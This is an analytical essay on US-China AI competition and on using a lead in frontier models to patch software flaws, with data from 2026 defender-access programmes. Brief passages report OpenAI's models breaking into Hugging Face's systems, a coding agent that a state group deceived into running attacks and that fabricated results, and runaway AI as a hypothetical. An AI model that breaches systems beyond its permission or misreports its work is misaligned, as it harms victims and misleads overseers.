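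In the roundtable, Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technology will turn out to be general-purpose. He adds that a payoff decades away is of little use to politicians. Ding replies that researchers can partly identify such technologies early, for instance by counting how many fields mention them in patents. He also thinks leaders can at least use his theory to see what to avoid, such as shutting out Chinese students who would join America's pool of AI engineers.

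David Kang objects that Japan, with about a third of America's population by his count, was never going to match its economy, so slow diffusion may not be what stopped it. China has four times America's population and needs only a quarter of its output per person to draw level. Ding answers that Japan had about half America's population, and that its economy reached 71% of America's size in the early 1990s, with output per person peaking at about 85% of the American level. China's economy is now around 65% of America's size. Japan's challenge was therefore serious, but this doesn't establish that diffusion decided the result. Kang's other explanation, that Japan avoided economic reforms it needed, remains plausible.

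Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI differs fundamentally from earlier technologies because it replaces workers faster and might drive its own spread. If so, the decades Ding expects diffusion to take could shrink to years, and an early start would matter more. In a newspaper interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding still describes a "diffusion marathon" in which AI spreads through an economy over decades.

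The theory gives a government reasons to train people, help ordinary firms adopt AI and avoid rules that would slow adoption for years, but little reason to rush the best model to market. Ding complains that American policymakers are too preoccupied with stopping cutting-edge inventions from leaking to China. He would presumably make the same complaint about officials who worry about a six-week delay.

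### Several races with different leaders

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND think that treating AI competition as a single race leaves out most of what matters. They count five races, including those to innovate, to put AI to military and intelligence use, and to use it across the economy. America has a narrow lead in innovation, with the best Chinese models only months behind. In military and intelligence use, American agencies buy slowly and get the newest models late, while China can turn commercial technology into military capability more quickly. In the wider economy, American companies excel in software, but China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has some factories that run without human workers.

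The fourth race, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, is the one Sacks wants to win. Kahl and Mitre criticise the administration for relying on market forces in this race. American investment goes to rich partners, while many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America get less attention. China offers these countries subsidised infrastructure and systems that are good enough. Faster launches in California do not help a country that cannot afford a data centre, so Kahl and Mitre propose government-backed finance for such countries.

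Kahl and Mitre call the fifth a race to the bottom, in which both countries cut corners on safety, and they want both to avoid it. Commercial speed is most likely to do damage here, because a firm can launch sooner by testing less. They still want America to compete hard in the other four. But a government that takes their list seriously cannot judge whether it is winning by one number, such as market share or a benchmark score.

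### Fast development, fast release or fast adoption

The commercial argument is often used to defend speed in developing, releasing and adopting AI, though its premises support some of these better than others. The three don't always go together. A firm can develop a model quickly and keep it from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or release a model that hardly anyone uses. A country can adopt AI quickly while buying all of it from abroad.

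Of the arguments for commercial speed, the one for fast adoption has the best support. Economic strength comes from using AI, and the evidence suggests that countries already have enough models to use. In Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025, cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States ranked only twenty-fourth for the share of people using generative AI. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which build few or no frontier models, were near the top. A European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand firms in late 2025 found that 27% did not use AI and only 7% used it significantly. Firms most often named a lack of skills as the obstacle, as Ding would predict. The Action Plan also identifies slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as the main bottleneck, rather than the supply of models.

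The plan is less consistent about the remedy. It attributes health care's slow adoption of AI partly to complex regulation, but also to distrust and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. Removing rules may simplify regulation but make the other two problems worse. A hospital board that reads about AI-run break-ins will probably be more willing to buy a product if someone it trusts has tested it.

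The case for fast release has some merit, because firms need revenue and a long general delay would leave foreign customers with Chinese products that are better than the American ones available to them. But the customers America is losing mostly want cheap models that they can run themselves. To win them back, American firms would have to publish good open-weight models, as the Action Plan encourages. An older or smaller model might be good enough, and it need not have the hacking capabilities that worry officials.

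Fast development has the weakest commercial case, because a model earns nothing until someone can use it, though firms must keep developing to have something better to sell next year. The more interesting argument for speed comes from security. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps fears a long period in which rival states approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people, without knowing how close the other is. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences get worse as the models improve. Kreps's proposal also depends on states being able to see each other's progress, so firms that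 race ahead in secret would lack the openness that is supposed to make speed safe.

Officials who accept the commercial argument can still ask a firm to wait a few weeks before selling a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. They have much less reason to make every business wait for every new model, since most businesses want help with invoices and customer service.

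## The case for using a lead to prepare defences

A few weeks' wait protects nobody unless defenders do something with those weeks. The security case for valuing a lead starts from this point and has four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in a few expensive models.
2. They then spread, whatever governments do.
3. Defenders who have a capability first can use it to find and repair weaknesses.
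4. The repairs still hold when attackers catch up.

On this account, a lead is only as valuable as the defensive work people do during it. A five-month lead in which nobody patches anything has no value, however many customers the firm wins. But a country needs to stay ahead only until it has finished patching.

### Why capabilities start expensive and get cheap

In 2023 Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown set out the economics behind the first two premises. Better algorithms and chips keep lowering the cost of training a model to a given level. More developers can afford that level each year (the access effect), and the richest developers can put the same savings into a better model (the performance effect). New capabilities, including dangerous ones, therefore tend to appear first among the biggest spenders and reach everyone else later.

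*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how fast the cost of a given capability can fall. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. If that pace continued, a new capability that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. A firm that still had $100 million to spend could by then train a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start.

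Falling costs alone do not explain why open-weight models trail the frontier by only four to six months. At Mosaic's pace, the cost of training falls by roughly a third to a half in that time, which is not enough for a small firm to afford a frontier model. The companies following the frontier are mostly well funded already, and how soon criminals get a capability depends heavily on when one of these companies publishes its weights. In the long run, though, cheaper training makes the spread of capabilities hard to stop.

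### Changing the surroundings instead of the model

Developers can make AI less dangerous by training a model to refuse some requests or by releasing it in stages. Bernardi and colleagues think governments rely too much on such measures, which become harder to enforce as the number of developers grows and also hinder honest users. They want more of what they call societal adaptation, which means accepting that a capability has spread and reducing the damage it does. They compare this to climate policy, where cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate are separate tasks.

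Adaptation can interrupt an attack at different points. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff and steal its documents. The company can avoid some attacks by making it hard to find out who works there. It can defend itself by training staff to spot such emails and letting very few people open the sensitive files. If the criminal gets in anyway, the company can still limit the harm, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones beforehand. For a power grid, the remedies include spare equipment and plans for rapid repair, which shorten a blackout no matter how the attacker got in.

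Estonia, which suffered a national-scale cyberattack in 2007, puts a lot of weight on limiting harm. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) is a doctrine that Estonian officials wrote with bankers, academics and a technology company. It calls for the government to decide which services must never fail and to make sure that no single incident is decisive, but it does not promise to keep attackers out. A country that prepares this way depends less on finding every flaw before its enemies do.

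### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner gives society a deadline for adapting, which Bernardi and colleagues do not. She calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Toner's reasoning depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A government that wants to know how close firms are to artificial general intelligence has what she calls a frontier target, and it can watch the few largest systems, which will always be expensive. A government that wants to stop a novice from hacking the power grid has a fixed-capability target, because it has to control one level of ability that gets cheaper every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking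 until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land. With AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster often runs on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Toner suggests using the buffer to teach infrastructure operators what is coming, build the best models into ordinary security products before attackers have equivalents, and plan for recovery after large attacks. Much of this work involves no AI. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers her list only as a sketch.

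Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. Earlier forecasts let work on defences begin before the dangerous model exists. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

### Earlier access for defenders, and defensive acceleration

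OpenAI has tried to widen the gap between defenders and attackers by choosing who gets its models first. *The Defender's Window*, an August 2026 post by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explains that the company had begun earlier that year to release its hacking-related capabilities only to trusted defenders. Brockman also describes a small trial on his personal website, in which OpenAI's agent found 13 security problems in about fifteen minutes and spent another hour fixing them. One was a setting that would have let strangers forge emails from him. He says attackers probably couldn't have exploited many of the 13 on their own. His website was also simple enough for him to approve every change, whereas a hospital cannot let an agent rebuild its patient records in an hour.

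OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a guide to continuous automated repair, identifies two advantages for defenders. They can let their agents read their own code directly, and they can use frontier models while most attackers are limited to open-weight ones. The model advantage lasts only until attackers have equally good models. Defenders keep their access to the code after that, although attackers can read open-source code too.

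In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader approach called defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure computing, rather than speed up or slow down technology in general. This approach doesn't depend on anyone having a lead, since an air filter protects a building regardless of who has the best AI model.

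The nearest equivalent in software is code that never had the flaws. Brockman says OpenAI is starting to train its models to write unusually secure code, and he expects them to help with formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. Toby Murray makes a similar case in *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*. Murray researches such methods at the University of Melbourne, so he is not a neutral judge of their importance. But he has a good argument that patching flaws one at a time becomes a poor way to keep software safe if AI makes them easy to find.

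### What the argument leaves out

Preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities altogether is a different aim. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to keep these capabilities away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner shares their fear of catastrophic attacks and favours short delays, but thinks a permanent ban would fail and that governments would have to spy on more and more people to enforce it. Both sides might therefore support the same six-week delay, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would want it to keep the model out of the wrong hands, while Toner would want to know what defenders repaired in the meantime. Toner also says that when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want only a delay of a year or two.

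A state that wants military superiority gains from being able to do things that particular rivals cannot. Defensive preparation is less competitive. When a browser's maker fixes a flaw, users in Beijing and Washington get the same update, and neither group is worse off because the other is safer. A country can also use a foreign firm's lead to prepare, if the firm gives the country's defenders access to its AI.

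Finally, a firm can use a lead to make the AI itself safer, for example by studying whether a new model obeys its instructions. Toner explicitly limits her argument to human misuse, and she is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escaped human control. Defending against misuse also helps a little against runaway models, because they find patched servers harder to break into, but patching doesn't stop them from trying. OpenAI's models, for example, reached Hugging Face's systems partly through flaws that somebody could have fixed.

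### Governments and firms take up the idea

On 22 June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a joint call to action. The agencies' leaders wrote about the change they expected frontier models to bring: "The timeline is not years, it is months." According to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*, they expected the public to have advanced AI hacking capabilities within the year, despite companies' efforts to restrict them. The agencies in effect accepted that these capabilities would spread, and asked organisations to prepare.

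The Five Eyes agencies gave little guidance on how to use the time. CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* describes a three-page statement that mostly repeated standard advice, such as patching quickly and keeping systems offline unless they need to be online. The agencies also urged defenders to use AI to find weaknesses sooner. The American cyber defence agency CISA had taken a more concrete step earlier that month, when it cut the deadline for government officials to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days.

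Firms use similar language. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, backed by more than a hundred organisations, describes a "limited window" for strengthening defences. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, defines the "defender's window" as a brief period in which rapid advances in AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". This resembles Toner's buffer, though OpenAI puts more emphasis on giving defenders advanced AI. OpenAI also wants governments to require that organisations developing, hosting or using AI models secure the systems they control. It admits that many of the problems, including insecure software and underfunded maintenance, are decades old.

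OpenAI sells the tools it wants defenders to use, so it has an obvious interest in the idea. Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in CPO Magazine, complains about the endless warnings of doom and points to the AI laboratories' conflict of interest, but he describes the warnings as a mixture of real danger and hype. Some of the same urgency comes from people who don't sell models. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls on every business that uses software to harden its defences, ideally within a few months, and on the American government to help decide which flaws to fix first.

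### A patch, a vaccine and a ventilation system

The premises hold better for some dangers than for others. A useful comparison is between a flaw in a web browser and a virus that someone designs with a model's help.

The dangers from hacking and pathogens both appear first in the most advanced AI models. Mythos Preview is the example for hacking, and the warning about pathogens that Toner cites came from OpenAI, one of the biggest spenders on AI.

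Hacking capabilities spread more easily than biological ones. Someone who downloads a good hacking model has most of what an attack requires, because the attack itself is software. Making a virus also takes a laboratory, materials and practical skill, so a government can still interfere after the knowledge has spread. Toner's list includes rules that make sellers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. The claim that capabilities spread whatever governments do is therefore roughly right for hacking, at least over a few years, but too pessimistic for biology.

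There is reasonable evidence that defenders can use access to a model to fix software flaws, though much of it comes from the company that supplies the models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the European Union's cyber agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, all of which now have published fixes. ENISA and a partner agency also used several frontier models to review 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. Poland's response team found six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's routers and confirmed that the fixes blocked attacks it had already observed, so attackers may have found those flaws first. None of these figures shows how many flaws the models missed.

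Suppose attackers get a capability five months after defenders do. A model may find a browser flaw within hours. The browser's maker might need two weeks to write and test a fix, and an agency that meets CISA's deadline would deal with the flaw three days later. Even a hospital that takes two months to install the update would finish well before attackers had the capability. The work would take longer if the model found flaws faster than engineers could fix them, but defenders would at least have time to fix the worst ones.

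A five-month lead is too short to develop a vaccine. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to emergency approval, which was exceptionally fast. Better AI might not have saved much of that time, because Moderna designed its vaccine within days, and trials and manufacturing took most of the rest. If defenders with a five-month lead worked at the same speed, attackers would have the capability for about six months before the vaccine was ready. Defenders also don't know which virus to vaccinate against, whereas they do know which browser to fix. For this reason Toner suggests drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens, factories that can quickly switch to making whatever is needed, and stocks of protective equipment.

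Better ventilation helps against any airborne virus, but builders have to visit every school, office and hospital. If the work takes five years, a government with a five-month lead has to start four years and seven months before the dangerous model exists. If officials persuaded a developer to withhold its weights for another six weeks, a five-month buffer would grow by more than a quarter. That is a lot of extra time for patching, but only about 2% of the time the builders need. For slow defences, a lead over other countries matters much less than a forecast made years ahead, or a decision to improve indoor air for ordinary health reasons.

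The slow defences last longer, however. A ventilation system keeps working when someone trains a better model, whereas a patch removes one flaw from the computers that install it, and a search can miss other flaws. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that a model can find, and each search has an 80% chance of catching each one. After one search, defenders have repaired about 80, and an attacker who later runs the same model will find about 16 of the remaining 20. If the defenders search twice, about 4 remain and the attacker finds roughly 3. Real searches are less independent because some flaws are hard for every search to find, but those are hard for the attacker to find too. Defenders with the same model should therefore search repeatedly before the lead runs out.

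Patches can also lead attackers to a flaw, as the Firefox exploits showed. Raieste and colleagues report that the time between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours, so a hospital that takes two months to install an update may still install it too late. Stronger models will also find flaws that earlier ones could not, so defenders have to start again with each generation. An illustrative chart in *Defense Factory* shows defenders catching up with the frontier and then keeping pace with it, but OpenAI notes that the curves are not measurements or predictions.

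Toner adds that the buffer could end early if someone invented a technique that made models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Delaying the next release would not help in that case.

### Objections and replies

Much of the useful defensive work does not require a lead. Outside experts cited in The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* argued that the new models were not an entirely new threat, and the agencies' main remedies are familiar. A hospital, for example, could have changed its default passwords at any time in the past twenty years. Murray compares buying AI defences before fixing such basics to having a robot dog guard an unlocked door. Defenders therefore have good reason to start now rather than wait for early access to a model. Early access still helps with flaws nobody knew about, and the prospect of capable attackers may persuade a board to pay for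 work it has put off.

#### Small organisations

Small organisations may be unable to use the help. Hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the capacity to run frontier hacking models themselves, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. Even if someone else ran the models for them, a water utility with one part-time technician would struggle to fix a list of 300 flaws.

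Defenders can do part of the work centrally. If the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, a utility only has to install the update. OpenAI's plan also relies on outside security companies that look after many small clients. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. The open letter recommends putting other protections around systems that a utility cannot patch without interrupting the water supply.

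These replies are only partly convincing. The outside companies reach their clients' computers through remote-management tools, which attackers also use. TechInformed cites a report by the security company Guardz in which abuse of such tools accounted for 26% of detections, more than any other campaign in its data on attacks against individual computers. A criminal who breaks into one provider may reach dozens of hospitals. A subsidy also cannot quickly produce the trained staff needed to check that a change is safe. Small organisations probably gain most from automatic updates and from software makers who get early access on their behalf.

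#### Tools that also serve attackers

Defensive tools also help attackers, as Murray acknowledges. Supporters of early access can accept this and still argue that defenders should have the tools sooner. But they have to choose between limiting access to a few users, which is safer, and widening it, which protects more people. That trade-off hardly arises with spare generators or air filters, which attackers cannot turn against anyone. This is the clearest advantage of Buterin's approach, although such equipment cannot secure software like web browsers.

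#### Using the lead for attack

A state might also use its lead to attack. The National Security Agency, whose cybersecurity chief signed the Five Eyes statement, both protects American computers and spies on foreign ones. If an agency like this uses an early model to find a flaw in a popular browser, it can report the flaw or keep it for spying. Keeping it leaves the agency's own citizens exposed. In 2017 a Windows exploit that experts widely attribute to the NSA leaked, and the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many victims had not installed it.

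Governments can reduce this risk by giving the browser's maker the same model at the same time, so that the repair does not depend on an intelligence agency choosing to report the flaw. They can also require agencies to report flaws unless there is a strong reason not to. A short lead gives agencies another reason to report, because a secret flaw is much less useful if criminals with an open-weight model are likely to find it within five months. That reason is weaker for an agency that wants to break into one network next week.

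## What happened in 2026 when defenders got access first

In 2026, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, put the security argument into practice. Each built models that were unusually good at hacking and let only selected defenders use that ability. Early access clearly helped defenders find flaws, but repairs came much more slowly, and many of the attacks reported since September did not depend on such flaws.

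### Who got Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead it set up a programme that let selected organisations use the model to search for flaws in important software. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their head start probably began in March.

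Some of the first flaws found were very old. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let outsiders crash any machine running it. FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The maintainers have fixed both.

Anthropic chose partners whose repairs would reach many other people, but a hospital not on the list could not use the model to check its own software. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, CyberScoop reported, after saying it would work with the American and allied governments on the expansion.

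In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds mock attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations that test power grids, flight systems and the like. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for Specialized Access.

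Anthropic also measured how much these access levels change what a user can do. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking exercises, with five attempts at each. For an ordinary account, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access the model completed 4, and with Red Team Access it completed 34. This suggests that a firm can sell a model widely and still withhold most of its hacking ability. However, the figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't measure how well the safeguards would resist someone determined to get around them.

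### Discovery and repair

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in the Firefox version two releases earlier.

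By October the count was much higher. Partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these flaws were rated high or critical. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, 33 partners responded, and developers had released over 9,300 patches.

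That is about one patch for every fourteen flaws. The share repaired is probably higher, since one patch can fix several flaws and a company that runs its own online service can fix it without releasing a patch. But most of the flaws may still have been there in October.

#### Following the open-source reports

Outsiders can follow the open-source work more closely because Anthropic publishes running totals. Claude first flags a candidate, meaning a suspected flaw that nobody has checked. A person, usually at an outside security firm, then tries to reproduce it. If the flaw is real, the project's maintainers get a private report and have to write a patch. The May figures for reports and patches appeared on a mailing list hosted by the security site Openwall (2026), and the November figures are in Anthropic (2026).

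| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled, from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws in that time and learned of only about 530 more patches, so the backlog grew from roughly 1,500 to 4,500. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it and Anthropic can miss those fixes.

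Checking candidates takes a lot of the time. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those that Claude rated high or critical, and found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating. Maintainers are even more sceptical. Patrick Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. A maintainer who trusts Claude's ratings will therefore put many ordinary bugs ahead of more important work.

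Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate of "real" findings also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from the service and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, with nine still to assess. Reports that a person has checked first are presumably better, but OSS Scanner leaves the checking to maintainers, who are already short of time.

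Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Businesses that repair their own code do much better. In three weeks, customers of a commercial Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Having staff responsible for the code seems to matter more for repair than having the best model.

#### How bad the repair record is

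Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, thinks the record is damning. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* about how few flaws had been patched, and thought there was "something fishy about the data".

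Garrity's comparison is too harsh. The 37,966 findings include thousands of unchecked guesses, and it makes little sense to blame anyone for not fixing those. The 217 fixes come from a public ledger that lists findings one by one, whereas Anthropic's dashboard gives 629. Garrity himself has traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, which suggests that the ledger is incomplete. His claim that Anthropic's numbers are inconsistent is better supported. In September the dashboard already showed 421 patches while the ledger showed 202. Even on the more favourable count, seven out of eight reported flaws had no known patch.

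Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes serious flaws, starting with those it reports from 1 January 2027. It will agree on longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure. The company says other models increasingly find the same bugs, so keeping them secret protects users for less time than it used to. Yet some serious flaws have already passed the 90-day deadline without being published.

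There is some independent evidence that other people are finding the same flaws. Garrity identified 18 that maintainers had patched before hearing from Anthropic. He misreads the roughly 1,700 ledger entries marked as duplicates as further evidence. Anthropic uses that label when Claude has found the same bug twice, so the entries provide little information about what anyone else has found.

### OpenAI sells the model and restricts the hacking

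OpenAI had also begun to limit its models' hacking-related capabilities to trusted defenders earlier in 2026. With GPT-6 Astra, it went further than Anthropic had in April by selling the model generally while restricting what ordinary customers could do with it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra reached "Critical", the top level for hacking ability in OpenAI's risk framework.

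OpenAI prepared for this partly by slowing down. In August it put a two-week pause on one kind of training for models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. It then required work on Astra to use isolated test systems and better protection for the model's weights. It was worried about theft and accidents as well as misuse, because its models had broken into Hugging Face the month before. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the break-in.

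OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. It also repeatedly tests the model against known jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its limits. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI says the public version has stricter limits and that customers need separate vetting to use its hacking functions.

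This approach avoids much of the commercial cost of Anthropic's because ordinary customers do not have to wait. But the protection depends on safeguards that millions of people can try to defeat, whereas with Mythos Preview it depended mostly on a short list of users. The flaws that ENISA and the Polish response team found using OpenAI's models are encouraging, but the results for defenders are hard to compare because OpenAI does not seem to publish a running count of reports and patches like Glasswing's.

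### How fast the frontier moved

While defenders worked through their backlog, the models got better at attacking. At the end of March 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on eighteen months of progress in a simulated attack on a company. As Woodward and Rogoyski recount, the best public models had gone from achieving almost nothing to completing more than half of the attack, though none had finished it, and a full attempt cost about £65.

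A week later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a network of about 20 weakly defended machines simulated by the AI Security Institute (AISI). By late May the model had solved both of the simulated networks AISI was then using, so AISI needed harder tests.

#### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building the hardest of them, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has encrypted internal traffic and automatic protection on its machines. The designers built a route for the attacker into The Last Ones but not into Zero Energy, and the NCSC found no complete route when it reviewed Zero Energy's design, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI told each model to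 gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no hints.

AISI published the results on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a fault in the test equipment cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeded only 80% of the time would succeed 12 times in a row only about once in fifteen tries.

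GPT-6.2 Astra was also much cheaper to run than GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for the newer model, against 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. The newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

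A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords, so the test shows what they can do once they are partly inside a network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will correct the mistake and test future models from both inside and outside the network. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's safeguards and one of Windows' stronger protections, and the software lacked recent patches.

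Nobody was guarding the test network either. A security team would have had 15 hours in a typical run to notice that something was wrong, and there is some reason to think it would have. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of evading detection, however, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The two organisations may have set different standards for hardening, which would explain the apparent conflict with AISI's result. The most exposed organisations are probably those with reasonable defences but nobody monitoring security alerts at night.

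AISI regards the test result as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human helper could improve on it. NCSC officials think Zero Energy may be better protected than many real company networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. He stressed that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

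Haigh expects open-weight models to reach this level during 2027, because they trail the frontier by four to six months. Counting from GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September, that lag would end between early January and early March. A hospital that first learned of the danger from the 1 December announcement might have only one to three months to prepare. OpenAI had published its own Critical rating in September, but few hospital managers read AI companies' risk classifications.

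AISI had expected no public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress had also outrun AISI's earlier forecasts, which it kept raising through the year. AISI underestimated the models despite having unusually good access to them, which casts doubt on the idea that states can start slow defences early because somebody will forecast the danger.

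### What attackers did

The best-documented AI-run attack took place seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Chinese state-sponsored group that deceived Anthropic's coding agent in September 2025 used unsophisticated, mostly open-source tools and intervened at only a few decision points. The agent attacked technology firms, banks, chemical companies and government bodies, sorted the stolen data and documented its work. It also fabricated results, so the hackers had to check its output by hand. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November.

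According to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), most documented criminal use of AI up to September 2026 involved closed models. RUSI also cites a Google report from May about criminals preparing a mass attack through a previously unknown flaw. Google had high confidence that AI had helped them develop the exploit. Glasswing is supposed to prevent this kind of attack.

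The attacks in Britain in the autumn were much cruder. In November the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had increased significantly since September, and that some had knocked out services or breached systems. The attackers combined security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. None of the weaknesses was new. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the tools typically look for systems exposed to the internet and try easily guessed passwords. With AI, attackers could find weaknesses in minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

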